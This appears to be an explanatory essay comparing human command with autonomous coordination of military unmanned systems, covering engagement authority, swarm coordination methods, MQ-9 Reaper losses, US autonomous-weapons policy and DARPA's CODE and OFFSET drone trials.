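# Human command and autonomous coordination in military unmanned systems, and how early autonomous systems can be exploited

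## The two ways of responding to a threat

Unmanned military systems are aircraft, boats and ground vehicles that carry no crew. Armed forces use them to watch an area, strike targets and intercept other drones. People have mostly commanded them one decision at a time, with somebody steering the vehicle or setting its route and somebody approving each use of its weapons. This is part of command and control, the people, rules and communications through which commanders direct a force. In coordinated autonomy, several vehicles share what they sense and divide the tasks among themselves without a person directing each one.

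The two ways differ most when something hostile is approaching and there is little time to answer it.

### From detection to engagement

Suppose a small drone flies toward an air base. Under both human command and autonomous coordination, the same six things have to happen before a weapon stops it. The two arrangements differ in who or what does them.

| Step | Human command | Coordinated autonomy |
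|---|---|---|
| Detect: notice that something is there | Radars and cameras pick it up; operators watch the displays | Each machine's sensors pick it up and alert the others |
| Track: keep a running estimate of where it is, how it moves and what it is | Software builds the track; operators check it and pass it on by radio network | The machines combine their reports into one shared set of tracks (sensor fusion) |
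| Identify: friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown | An officer applies agreed criteria, such as coded radio replies from friendly aircraft (identification friend or foe, or IFF) | Software applies the criteria |
| Decide: whether to use a weapon | An officer with the right to do so gives permission | A person approves, or holds a veto, or has set the limits beforehand |
| Assign: which weapon takes which target | A control centre or a local unit chooses | The machines divide the targets among themselves |
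| Engage: carry out the attack | A crew fires | The chosen machine attacks |

Machines do some of the work in the middle column. *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine for air defence, includes aircraft carriers, warships with the Aegis radar and missile system, and the Army's Patriot missile batteries among the systems that can identify a contact automatically. Automatic identification saves time in a crowded sky, but it brings a risk of firing on friends or civilians, or of sparing an enemy. Some missile systems can also fire automatically when there are too many targets for a crew to handle. The two arrangements therefore differ mainly in the steps of deciding and assigning.

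Military law and practice treat permission to shoot as a separate authority, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish from two lesser ones. An officer with authority to identify may label a contact as hostile. An officer with authority to commit may get a weapon ready, for instance by sending a fighter to intercept or telling a missile battery to follow the target. Only an officer with engagement authority may order or permit the use of a weapon against a target. Even when one unit holds the authority both to commit and to engage, it must decide to engage separately.

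Engagement authority starts with the joint force commander, who normally delegates it to an area air defence commander, who may delegate it further to regions and sectors. Each delegation saves time, but a commander may prefer to keep the authority at a higher level so that a junior headquarters does not widen a conflict by accident. Ballistic missiles leave so little time that the doctrine calls for delegation to the lowest practical level. However, the authority to fire the interceptors that defend the American homeland against long-range missiles comes from the President. Small drones have also led to authority being delegated further down. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), the commander of a single base may defend it with the base's own weapons if delegated the authority to do so.

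Human commanders can control fire by setting a standing rule for an area and a period instead of deciding on each shot. Under "weapons tight", the normal setting, crews may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly, and under "weapons hold", only in self-defence or on a direct order. A higher headquarters usually monitors its units as they choose their own targets and intervenes only when necessary. This looks much like a human supervising an autonomous system with a veto, except that the subordinates are people.

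### In the loop and on the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A human is in the loop when a person must approve each engagement before it happens, and on the loop when the machine acts unless a supervising person stops it. *Letting Go of the Loop* (Heins, 2018) adds a third case, off the loop, in which nobody can intervene once the mission has begun. Heins, an Air Force major at the Naval War College, supported this third option. He argued that an enemy who automates the decision to kill will act faster than a force that waits for approvals, so American commanders would have to give up some control or lose.

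"On the loop" covers several different jobs. *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms* (Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich, 2026) distinguishes a supervisor who watches constantly and can step in at once, one who reviews the machine's actions from time to time, and one who sets limits before it starts. Only constant watching lets a person stop an attack that is about to happen, while periodic review changes what the machine does next time. Setting limits beforehand, with no contact afterwards, is hard to distinguish from what Heins calls "off the loop."

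People have trouble staying alert when they constantly watch a machine do the work. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich, both at the German Aerospace Center, warn that long quiet spells followed by a sudden demand to intervene harm performance. An operator's formal power to veto the machine's actions may therefore provide less control than it appears to. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich would prefer to give the operator an active task.

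American policy leaves room for all of these. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Pentagon's 2012 Directive 3000.09 defined a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further operator input. In the 2023 version, the U.S. Department of Defense required designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." That wording does not require a person to approve every shot. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, worried that a rushed revision could shorten testing or curtail commanders' judgement. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an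 Overhaul* points out that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

### One autonomous drone, or several that cooperate

A drone that can navigate, recognise a target and attack it unaided is autonomous, but a group of such drones is not coordinated if none takes account of the others. Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren’t Swarming Yet — But They Could*, imagine two fleets of 500 drones. In the blue fleet, one operator directs scripted formations, and each drone picks a nearby enemy by itself. The red drones use short-range radio links to maintain a common picture and assign one drone to each target. Several blue drones may be wasted on the same enemy, while the red drones avoid this and can keep cooperating when jamming cuts them off from headquarters.

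The size of a drone fleet is little guide to whether the drones coordinate among themselves or follow central commands. Intel flew 1,218 drones in a light show for the 2018 Winter Olympics, and an external computer commanded them all. Heins took a Chinese show of 1,108 drones as a demonstration of self-organisation. *Swarm Robotics* (2020), a study from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, is more careful. It says that an observer who does not know the software often cannot tell whether such drones are cooperating or flying set paths.

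Bates and Quick use the word "swarm" only for groups with no leader and no central controller, and they had found none that met this definition. (Bates runs a company that licenses software for such groups.) UNIDIR defines a swarm more loosely, as a group of unmanned vehicles that adjust their behaviour to one another by any method. This definition is more practical because it lets one compare different designs.

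A swarm can coordinate autonomously while a person stays in the loop for the decision to shoot. UNIDIR gives the example of an operator who picks a target and authorises the whole swarm to attack it, after which the swarm chooses which member to send based on distance and payload.

### Four ways to coordinate a group

Scharre (2015), in *Commanding the Swarm*, sets out four ways to do it, running from the most centralised to the least.

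With a central controller, every drone in the group sends its information to one planner, which assigns each drone a task. Because the planner has everyone's information, it can find a good plan quickly. But an enemy who destroys the planner may cripple the group. Designers can name a successor in advance, such as the drone with the lowest tail number, though this works only if that drone has the equipment to lead.

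A hierarchy puts squad leaders between the top and the rest of the group. These leaders can keep their squads working when longer radio links fail. But orders have to pass through each layer, and the delay grows with the size of the group. UNIDIR's experts thought a hierarchy worked best in small groups.

Members can also bid or vote. In an auction for an incoming target, each drone might broadcast its distance from the target and its remaining ammunition, and the best-placed drone takes the task. This method suits weak radio links because the messages are short, and it does not depend on a leader surviving. However, agreement may take several rounds while the target keeps moving.

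Finally, each drone can follow simple local rules, such as keeping a set distance from its neighbours and turning when they turn, much as starlings do. If the drones coordinate only by watching one another, an enemy has no messages between them to jam. But the whole group's behaviour is hard to predict, even when engineers know exactly how they built each drone.

A single swarm can mix these. It might share data by consensus and still follow one leader along a route.

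Researchers disagree about whether central or decentralised control better suits a weapon. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich conclude that a central controller with backups is best for high-stakes missions, but their own ratings do not fully support this. They rate central control as medium for surviving faults and for robust communications, even with backups, and rate decentralised designs high on both. These scores summarise trends in other people's studies rather than measurements. Their case is stronger on oversight, because a commander can understand and overrule a single decision point but mostly cannot do the same with dozens of drones coordinating among themselves. Bates and Quick expect an enemy to attack that decision point first. The two positions are compatible, since a single decision point makes a group easy to supervise and also easy to disable. Neither pair reports a trial of its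 preferred design against an opponent.

### Twenty drones in 100 seconds

In a hypothetical attack, twenty drones appear on the radar together, and all will reach the base within 100 seconds. The defenders have tracked every drone and have a weapon ready for each. But only one officer has engagement authority, and he needs 15 seconds to look at each track and approve an attack on it, so he can approve at most six attacks in that time.

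At 15 seconds per approval, the officer can clear only six of the twenty drones in 100 seconds, so the other fourteen arrive with nobody cleared to shoot at them. Clearing all twenty would take 300 seconds. Extra missiles would not help, but extra officers would. Three working in parallel could clear eighteen drones, and four could clear all twenty, provided that no two of them worked on the same track. The other remedy is to change what the one officer does.

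| The officer's role | Drones cleared in time | Attention each drone gets |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each drone | 6 | 15 seconds |
| Approves groups of four, 15 seconds per group | 20, after 75 seconds | Less than 4 seconds |
| Holds a veto | 20, at once | 15 seconds for at most six drones, none for the rest |

The figure of six is generous because it leaves out missile flight time and the chance that some drones arrive before the officer gets to them. Group approval also assumes that judging four drones takes no longer than judging one, which is plausible for a tight formation but much less so for four scattered contacts.

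The example measures only speed, because it assumes that all twenty tracks are hostile. Suppose one is a friendly aircraft that the software has mislabelled. An officer who must approve each engagement would check the track before any weapon fired at it, but might still misjudge it. An officer with a veto, checking tracks in random order, has at best a 30 per cent chance of reaching the friendly aircraft within the 100 seconds, and a lower chance if the weapons fire promptly. Replacing approval with a veto removes the queue by letting most engagements go ahead unexamined.

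Whether that is a good trade depends on three questions. The evidence ranges from Iraq's air defences in 1991 to Ukrainian and American drones in 2026. If machines could have sensed and responded to a threat together, why did command structures rule that out? When many sensors feed one shared picture, how can the system filter their reports so that one error does not reach every weapon? Is an early autonomous system easier for an enemy to fool or break than a human command structure, which can also be slow and mistaken?

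## Reaper drones and the rule of one crew per aircraft

The US Air Force has used human crews to command armed drones for more than two decades, mostly two models made by General Atomics. The MQ-1 Predator retired in 2018, and the larger, faster MQ-9 Reaper is still in service. Both can carry missiles and circle over an area for many hours while filming it. For nearly all of the time it has flown them, the Air Force has assigned one crew to each aircraft in the air. When two Reapers patrol together, their crews have to coordinate a response to any threat by talking or typing to one another, because the aircraft cannot do so on their own.

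### The crew, the link and the approval

The pilot flies the aircraft and fires its weapons, while a sensor operator steers the cameras and keeps a laser on the target to guide the missile. A photograph by Shoemaker in *Predators, Reapers break flying record* (2012) shows a typical pair on a training flight in New Mexico, with a major as pilot and a technical sergeant as sensor operator. Crews work in a ground control station, a cabin with screens and flight controls. Missions last longer than a working shift, so several crews may take turns with one aircraft.

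The station is often in the United States while the aircraft is on the other side of the world, and a satellite about 35,800 kilometres above the equator connects them. Video travels from the aircraft up to the satellite and down to the ground, and the pilot's command makes the same trip in reverse. Those four legs add up to at least 143,000 kilometres, which takes a radio signal nearly half a second. Processing the video and sending it through ground networks adds more time, so crews generally work with a delay of one to two seconds. The delay is too long for a safe landing, so a second crew near the runway handles take-off and landing by direct radio. It hardly matters when a crew is watching a building, but a missile flying at 1,000 metres per second covers up to two kilometres before even an instant reaction from the pilot can take effect.

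The crew seldom decides alone to attack. When the aircraft is supporting troops, a specially trained controller describes the target, confirms that the crew is looking at the right one and clears the pilot to fire. In other strikes, a commander with engagement authority, usually in an operations centre, makes the decision with advice from a military lawyer. Staff first check the target's identity and estimate the likely harm to civilians. The pilot can still call off the attack if, for example, somebody walks into view. The process may take minutes or hours.

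If the link fails, the autopilot follows a route that the crew loaded beforehand. The aircraft usually circles for a while in case the link returns, then flies through a series of set points toward its base, where the local crew can take over by radio. It does not look for targets or fire at them. Most small drones fare worse, and CSIS notes that they fall or drift off course once they lose their operators. But the route was planned for a broken radio, and an aircraft whose link is being jammed by an enemy will fly the same predictable path.

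Even a crew assigned to a single aircraft sometimes loses control of it. In September 2009 a Reaper over Afghanistan stopped responding to its crew and kept flying toward the border, and the Air Force sent a crewed fighter to shoot it down.

### Losses in 2002, 2025 and 2026

On 23 December 2002 an Iraqi MiG-25 fighter shot down a Predator over southern Iraq, where American and British aircraft were enforcing a no-fly zone. Iraqi fighters had gone after Predators before, so the Air Force had armed this one with Stingers, small heat-seeking missiles. When the two aircraft fired at each other, the Stinger apparently followed the Iraqi missile's heat instead of the fighter's.

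The remote crew responded but still lost the aircraft. A MiG-25 can fly at more than twice the speed of sound, while a Predator's top speed was about 217 kilometres per hour, so quicker decisions would probably not have saved it. Several Predators firing together might have had a better chance, but they had not been designed to do this.

Ground-based missiles have since done far more damage. In late April 2025, US officials told the Associated Press that Houthi forces in Yemen had shot down seven Reapers in under six weeks. DeCamp (2026), in *US Lost 25% of Its Reaper Drones During Iran War*, reports more than 20 losses over Yemen in 2024 and 2025 combined.

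The United States lost more Reapers in the 2026 war with Iran. By 8 July Iran had shot down 30, according to a US official quoted in ABC News' *Iran has shot down 30 US Reaper drones, US official says* (2026). On 13 August the Washington Post reported that the United States had lost at least 45, about a quarter of the fleet. Lucas (2026), in *US War on Iran, Day 169*, traces that report to three US officials. Congressional Research Service data, cited in Army Recognition's *U.S. Military Records 81 Aircraft Lost or Damaged in Iran War* (2026), also include 45 Reapers among the 81 American aircraft lost or damaged. Pentagon officials worried that the campaign was using up drones faster than industry could replace them, according to Ynet's *25% of US Reaper drone fleet lost in war with Iran* (2026).

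The figure of 45 may include accidents, so the difference between it and 30 does not show that Iran shot down another 15 in five weeks. Rhodes (2026), in *Donald Trump War Drains 45 MQ-9 Reaper Drones*, ties some of the crashes to lost operator links. If that is correct, remote command directly caused some of the losses, but the claim needs better support than a single minor news site.

These totals also don't show how many aircraft a coordinated response would have saved. A Reaper cruises at about 370 kilometres per hour and cannot outrun an air defence missile. But a group that shared warnings could turn back as soon as a radar locked on to one member, or use one aircraft to jam the radar while the others left. The Air Force would have to equip the aircraft to do this and give them permission.

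### One pilot and four Predators

The Air Force tried to loosen the rule of one crew per aircraft. In September 2005, after six months of preparing training and safety plans, a test unit in Nevada began operational trials of Multi-Aircraft Control, a ground station from which one pilot could fly four Predators. *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system* (Dumboski, 2006) reports that the system became operational in March 2006 and that the Air Force used it over Iraq. Pilots of the 15th Reconnaissance Squadron learned on real missions, starting with one or two aircraft and moving up to three, and were due to reach four by January 2007.

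The pilot could actively engage a target with only one aircraft at a time. The other three flew near fixed targets, on what the U.S. Air Force's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties* calls "standby status". Each aircraft kept its own sensor operator, so the new station needed five people at any moment, instead of the four pilots and four sensor operators required under the usual rule. The arrangement also needed fewer ground stations, which were scarce. But the aircraft did not divide up targets or warn one another, and the pilot had more of them to look after.

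According to SatNews' *Multiple “Flying Remotely By The Seat Of Their Fatigue Pants”* (2009), by May 2009 the Air Force was again describing its practice as one crew and one station per Predator, though its chief of staff still wanted pilots to fly more than one aircraft. Cook and Smallman (2013) write in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems* that the Predator effort had "limited success". In 2019 a General Atomics manager told Janes that the Air Force had not adopted the earlier system. He was presenting a successor that let one pilot control several Reapers, but only in transit and on routine surveillance.

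The Air Force does not seem to have publicly explained why it dropped the practice, so any account is partly guesswork. The most likely reason is that several quiet flights can become busy at once. A general quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expanding Creech UAV Capabilities* suggested that sensor operators could watch a site without much help and that the pilot could easily take over for an airstrike. That works for one airstrike, but the Air Force also needs spare pilots standing by in case two aircraft find targets at the same time or a missile battery fires on all four, and those extra pilots cancel out much of the saving.

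Cook and Smallman, who work for a Californian research company, give another reason, the design of control stations. They found that the stations were already barely adequate for a crew with a single vehicle. Engineers tended to keep old displays and add to them, so problems that investigators had identified almost ten years earlier remained.

### How many vehicles one person can handle

Researchers on human control of robots have a simple formula for this, called fan-out:

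vehicles per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can operate acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator must spend on it before leaving it alone again. If each drone can be left for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to 60 / 15 = 4 others while the first flies unattended. One operator can therefore handle five drones in total.

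| Situation | Neglect time | Interaction time | Vehicles per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet flight | 60 seconds | 15 seconds | 5 |
| Each vehicle needs more attention because of a threat | 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 2 |
| The threat also makes it unsafe to leave a vehicle for long | 15 seconds | 60 seconds | 1 (1.25, rounded down) |

The last row shows the Air Force's rule of one crew per aircraft. The figures are illustrative, but they show fairly clearly that an operator's capacity drops when the vehicles most need help.

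A single threatened aircraft can make this arrangement unsafe. If one of the five drones needs 60 seconds of attention and the others still need 15 each, a full round takes 120 seconds. Each of the other four then goes unattended for 105 seconds, although it can safely manage only 60. The formula also overstates how many drones one operator can handle, because it assumes that switching between drones takes no time and that they need attention in turn.

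Neglect time, however, depends on the vehicle's design. A pilot could safely leave a Reaper alone for longer, even under attack, if it could detect a missile, turn away and release decoys by itself. Fan-out therefore explains why one pilot could not defend five Reapers, but not why Reapers needed a pilot to defend them.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy did not require a human in the loop. Horowitz (2025), who oversaw the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 at the Pentagon, calls the requirement a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the policy. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons either, but anyone in the Pentagon who wants to develop one must take it through a review by senior officials or show that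 it qualifies for an exemption.

The 2012 version set up two rounds of review, one before formal development and another before a unit could field the weapon. It was meant to prevent failures that lead to unintended attacks. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it lists human error, enemy cyber attacks, faulty software and degraded communications among the possible causes.

Semi-autonomous weapons such as the Reaper, which attack only targets that a person has selected, did not need the senior review. However, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned aircraft lost communications, it was not allowed to choose and attack targets that an authorised person had not already selected. A Reaper that lost its link could therefore not be allowed to attack targets of its own choosing unless senior officials had approved it as an autonomous weapon.

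The 2012 directive also exempted automatic weapons that defend a base or vehicle against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided that a person supervised them and they did not select human beings as targets. This exemption covered only "manned" bases and vehicles, such as a ship with sailors aboard, so an automatic weapon protecting a Reaper did not qualify. Jamming and other non-lethal measures against equipment were exempt whether or not anybody was aboard.

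The 2023 version removed that difference by exempting supervised weapons that defend deployed unmanned vehicles and vessels against attacking equipment. Most of its other changes tidied up the existing policy. Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that the new version did not radically change the policy and was an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense saw few new limits but a much clearer procedure, with a flowchart and a working group to guide applicants. One of them, Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, thought the purpose was to give commanders and project managers a green light.

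The June presidential memorandum ordered an update to the policy by 3 September, but as of late 2026 it is unclear whether a new version exists. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum promises both faster adoption of AI and systems that stay "robust, steerable, controllable".

Congress is trying to write parts of the policy into law. A Senate committee's defence bill for 2027 would put the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The House committee's version would extend the directive to mission-planning software, which an analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called a "big change". The 2026 defence act already deals with notification of Pentagon waivers of the senior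 review, in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*.

### Why people stayed in command

Legal responsibility is a good explanation for keeping people in charge of strikes, since only people can answer for an unlawful attack, but it is a weaker explanation for the Reaper's lack of automatic defenses. A Reaper that turns away from a missile or warns the Reaper beside it is not attacking anyone. It needs no engagement authority, and Directive 3000.09 did not forbid either action. If legal responsibility were the main obstacle, the Air Force would likely have built Reapers that defended themselves automatically and waited for permission to strike, which it did not do.

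Airspace safety is another reason for the rule. Reapers share the sky with crewed aircraft, and their remote pilots cannot watch for other aircraft from a cockpit window. A group of drones that suddenly scattered could cause a collision. The Air Force's large drones also had a poor safety record. Cook and Smallman cite a combined accident rate of 9.31 per 100,000 flying hours for the Predator, the Reaper and the Global Hawk, a high-flying surveillance drone. That was about three times the Air Force average of 3.03. But people contributed to most of the unmanned aircraft accidents between 1994 and 2003, which is a reason to automate more of the flying. The risk of collision is a weaker reason for the rule where commanders can keep a block of airspace clear.

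Incompatible software cannot explain why two Reapers failed to cooperate, since the same company made both aircraft and their control stations. It does make it hard for drones from different companies to work together, because manufacturers still sell drones with their own control software, which CSIS says handles only their own aircraft. The Pentagon is trying to bring its scattered drone programmes together under an Autonomous Warfare Command, which the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced in September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is due to begin work by 1 October 2027, according to a memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

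Limited bandwidth is a reason for more autonomy rather than for one crew per aircraft. Every Reaper that sends live video to a distant crew uses scarce satellite capacity, which limits how many can fly. An aircraft that made more of its own decisions would need to send less data. Short messages between neighbouring aircraft also need little capacity, though someone would have had to fit the radios and write the software.

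Distrust and immature technology are hard to separate, because it is reasonable to distrust equipment that does not work yet. In 2026 CSIS found that nobody had yet fielded a drone that could take a goal and do everything else unaided, from planning a route to choosing how to strike. It would be unfair to blame commanders for refusing in 2005 something that engineers had not managed two decades later. This is only a partial defence, however, because sharing a warning and turning away is much easier than conducting a whole attack.

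The remaining explanation is command culture, the habit of expecting a person to decide. It was not decisive by itself, because American forces have accepted automatic weapons elsewhere. For decades, Navy ships have carried guns that can find and fire on an incoming missile without a separate human decision, and Patriot and Aegis also have automatic modes. All three protect people from attacks that leave only seconds to respond, and their targets are mostly missiles and aircraft. A Reaper strike often targets people, and the crew may have hours to decide. If the Reaper itself is shot down, no one aboard is killed. American forces were therefore quicker to accept automation where delay could kill their own people than where it would lose them a drone.

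Culture probably did influence where they drew that line, and the word "manned" in the 2012 directive made it official. But the US kept losing Reapers after the 2023 exemption for unmanned vehicles. This is only weak evidence that the rule mattered little, since new defences take years to build and the Air Force had already stopped ordering Reapers. Ukraine and Russia offer a better comparison because both have improvised their drone forces in wartime and are far less attached to American procedure. Yet CSIS counts three to six people for a typical strike by one small drone, including a pilot for each aircraft and a commander who approves the attack.

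Law and commanders' preferences were probably enough to keep a person in charge of strikes, whatever the technology could do. The obstacle to autonomous self-defence was mainly the aircraft. The Air Force had bought slow drones for use where few enemies could shoot back, and had not equipped them to protect themselves or one another.

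## Drones that divided the work themselves in DARPA's trials

While the Air Force was assigning a crew to each Reaper, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was paying companies to build groups of drones that one person could command. Two of its programmes became the main public experiments with such groups. CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) ran from 2015 to 2019 and developed software that let existing types of military aircraft work as a team. OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) ran from 2017 to 2021 and tested large groups of small, cheap drones and ground robots in mock towns.

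### What the CODE aircraft shared

Drones that need constant instructions are of little use in a "denied environment", where an enemy jams radio links and satellite navigation. DARPA's *Establishing the CODE for Unmanned Aircraft to Fly as Collaborative Teams* (2015) describes the aim of having one person command six or more aircraft.

Each aircraft was to keep assessing its own condition and surroundings, share data with the others and negotiate who would do what. If the team lost a member or met an unexpected threat, it could reassign the work or recruit another CODE aircraft from friendly forces nearby. DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps* (2016) gives the example of a commander who circles several aircraft on a screen, names them Group 1 and tells them to search an area. The software divides the area among them and reassigns their previous jobs to the aircraft outside the group.

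The software then either carried out the new plan or waited for the commander to approve it, depending on rules set before the mission. Changing those rules was therefore enough to switch the same aircraft between human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control.

DARPA's announcements do not describe how the aircraft divided the tasks among themselves, but an example with two drones is enough to show what a method for doing this must do.

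### Two drones and two contacts

Suppose drones A and B have to inspect two unidentified contacts. The cost of each inspection is the flying time in minutes.

| | Contact 1 | Contact 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 4 | 5 |
| Drone B | 5 | 9 |

A simple method is to assign the shortest flight first. That sends A to contact 1 for 4 minutes and leaves B with contact 2 for 9, a total of 13. The best joint plan sends A to contact 2 and B to contact 1, for 5 + 5 = 10. A flies one minute longer, which saves B four minutes, and the drones finish inspecting both contacts in five minutes instead of nine.

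A planner needs all four numbers to find the better plan. The planner can be a central computer, or each drone can work out the plan itself once the two have exchanged their numbers. If the link fails before the exchange, each drone chooses alone. A chooses contact 1 because 4 is less than 5, and B chooses it because 5 is less than 9, so neither inspects contact 2.

When the link fails after the drones have agreed on a plan, each can carry on with its own part until something changes. If a third contact appears, or A crashes, B cannot tell whether A is dealing with the new contact or has left contact 2 uninspected. Designers can give the drones a fallback rule, such as "when out of touch, A takes whatever is furthest east". This stops them from duplicating work, but it may send one drone on a long trip when the other is closer.

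### Jamming that existed only in software

CODE's teams tested their software on the RQ-23 Tigershark, a light propeller aircraft with about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA had in mind. Lockheed Martin and Raytheon each flew a version in California in 2017, and DARPA picked Raytheon to finish the work.

The larger tests took place at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of ground and flight tests with up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones. A human commander gave the aircraft objectives, and they had to find and attack targets behind a simulated network of air defences. Some of the targets appeared without warning. The test team cut off communications and satellite navigation for long periods, and the aircraft kept working toward the commander's original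 plan.

In February 2019, six Tigersharks flew four demonstration runs against simulated targets and threats. DARPA (2019) reports up to 14 simulated aircraft alongside them, while *APL Researchers Know the CODE to Unmanned Aircraft Program's Success*, from Johns Hopkins APL, the university laboratory that built the test network, reports 24. When the CODE aircraft lost contact with their operators, they could still share information and change their plan if a new threat appeared, whereas a Reaper falls back on a preloaded route.

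*The DARPA CODE White Force Network* (Scheidt, Lutz and Sturim, 2017) explains how the test network also simulated the loss of communications in the California flights without jamming real radios. When an aircraft came within range of an imaginary jammer, an onboard program intercepted its incoming messages before they reached the CODE software. To imitate the loss of GPS, the program fed the CODE software a position that drifted increasingly far from the true one. The autopilot kept the correct position, so a second program had to remove the error from the steering commands.

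Each aircraft kept a separate radio link to its safety crew. If that link dropped for more than a set time, a switch disconnected the CODE equipment so that the crew could recover the aircraft by the usual procedure. These precautions were reasonable for experimental software, but they meant that the CODE software never had to cope with a real loss of all contact in those flights.

The test network recorded where each aircraft was in relation to the jammers, which messages it received and where it was heading. Engineers could use these records to check that the simulated jamming had worked and to compare the two companies' designs. However, DARPA's announcements of the 2018 and 2019 results do not report what share of the targets the aircraft found, how many aircraft the simulated missiles would have destroyed, or how six separate crews would have done on the same mission. The flights are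 good evidence that a team of drones could keep coordinating after its commander dropped out, but they do not measure how well the team fought.

### More than a hundred robots in a mock town

OFFSET aimed to give infantry units swarms of 250 or more drones that they could use in cities (Steinquest, 2021, *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program*). DARPA held six field exercises, with larger groups each time. In the third, Raytheon's team used up to 55 drones and 30 ground robots. At the last, held in November 2021 at Fort Campbell on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee, the team had 140 real vehicles in its launch area on a single day.

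Raytheon's commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed a model of the town. He could order a "tactic", such as surveying the outside of a building, without saying which vehicles should do it. The dispatcher, a program that Scharre would call a central controller, then picked nearby vehicles with the right cameras, and each vehicle planned its own route. A dispatcher that fills one request at a time with the nearest vehicles can end up with the 13-minute plan instead of the 10-minute one. The team did not report how far its assignments fell short of the best possible ones.

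The Raytheon team's vehicles and dispatcher communicated through a base station, as mobile phones do. Northrop Grumman, which led the other team, used a mesh network, in which vehicles can talk directly and relay one another's messages. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, by Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), who built the Northrop system, cites the Raytheon team's own finding that relying on a base station raised the risk of collisions. Two drones flying side by side could not warn each other unless both were connected to the base station.

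DARPA also let outside researchers test their methods. At the third exercise, one group tried a decentralised search method in which each vehicle keeps comparing where the swarm has spent its time with where the commander wants it to look, and moves to reduce the difference. According to *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), at worst the swarm performs only as well as a single vehicle. This guarantee is useful when communication links fail, though searching an area is easier to divide among vehicles than attacking a target.

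Before the last exercise, Janes reported that Northrop and Raytheon would each try to have one operator control more than 200 vehicles. Northrop reached 174, with 84 drones and 90 ground robots. C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reports that one Raytheon operator controlled 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones.

The most detailed record suggests a lower number for Raytheon. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers "Yes!" All three worked on the Raytheon team's system. On 16 November one commander had 91 real vehicles available and sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once. The team then added 30 simulated vehicles, and by the end of the two-hour shift he had used 103 different vehicles. The next day a commander had more than 100 vehicles on tasks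 at once, all of them simulated. The shift with 140 real vehicles had two commanders, who split the town between them.

### How hard the commanders worked

Adams and colleagues also measured the strain on the commanders, a long-standing source of doubt about swarms. A chest strap recorded each commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone recorded his speech. Software combined these data with readings from a noise meter to estimate his total workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, where 60 or more counted as overload. About every ten minutes, an experimenter also asked him to rate his own workload, stress and fatigue.

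Over twelve shifts the software produced 12,181 usable estimates, of which 377 (3.1 per cent) indicated overload. The published figure is 3.2 per cent, apparently because the researchers divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total. Some periods were much harder than the average.

| Period | Estimates | In overload | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve shifts | 12,181 | 377 | 3.1% |
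| 16 November, first 35 minutes | 432 | 70 | 16.2% |
| 16 November, rest of the shift | 1,216 | 57 | 4.7% |
| 17 November, midday shift | 1,250 | 76 | 6.1% |

The first 35 minutes on 16 November were a demonstration for important visitors. The team planned to launch everything at once and keep as many vehicles moving as possible. Vehicles blocked one another's paths, and the commander stepped in to free them earlier than he normally would have.

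On 17 November the radio network failed repeatedly for an hour and a half, and each network restart meant restarting every vehicle. The longest unbroken overload of the exercise came while the commander was trying to get the system working with 30 simulated vehicles. It lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, more than twice as long as the 100-second attack on the air base in the earlier example.

Later in the same shift the team launched real drones in gusts of 28 miles per hour, and drones of one older model began falling out of the sky. The researchers think the wind probably tilted them beyond their limits, after which they stopped correcting themselves. The commander had received no position reports since the launch and could not call the drones back until somebody restored the feed. In another shift the reports arrived at least half a minute late.

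The commanders found choosing vehicles by hand the most tiring. One felt "red lined" when he could not trust the dispatcher, because it mixed real and simulated drones and a wrong choice could have launched a real one next to the safety crew. This fits the fan-out formula, since automatic assignment shortens the time each vehicle needs from the commander. It also means the commander's workload rises when the automation fails.

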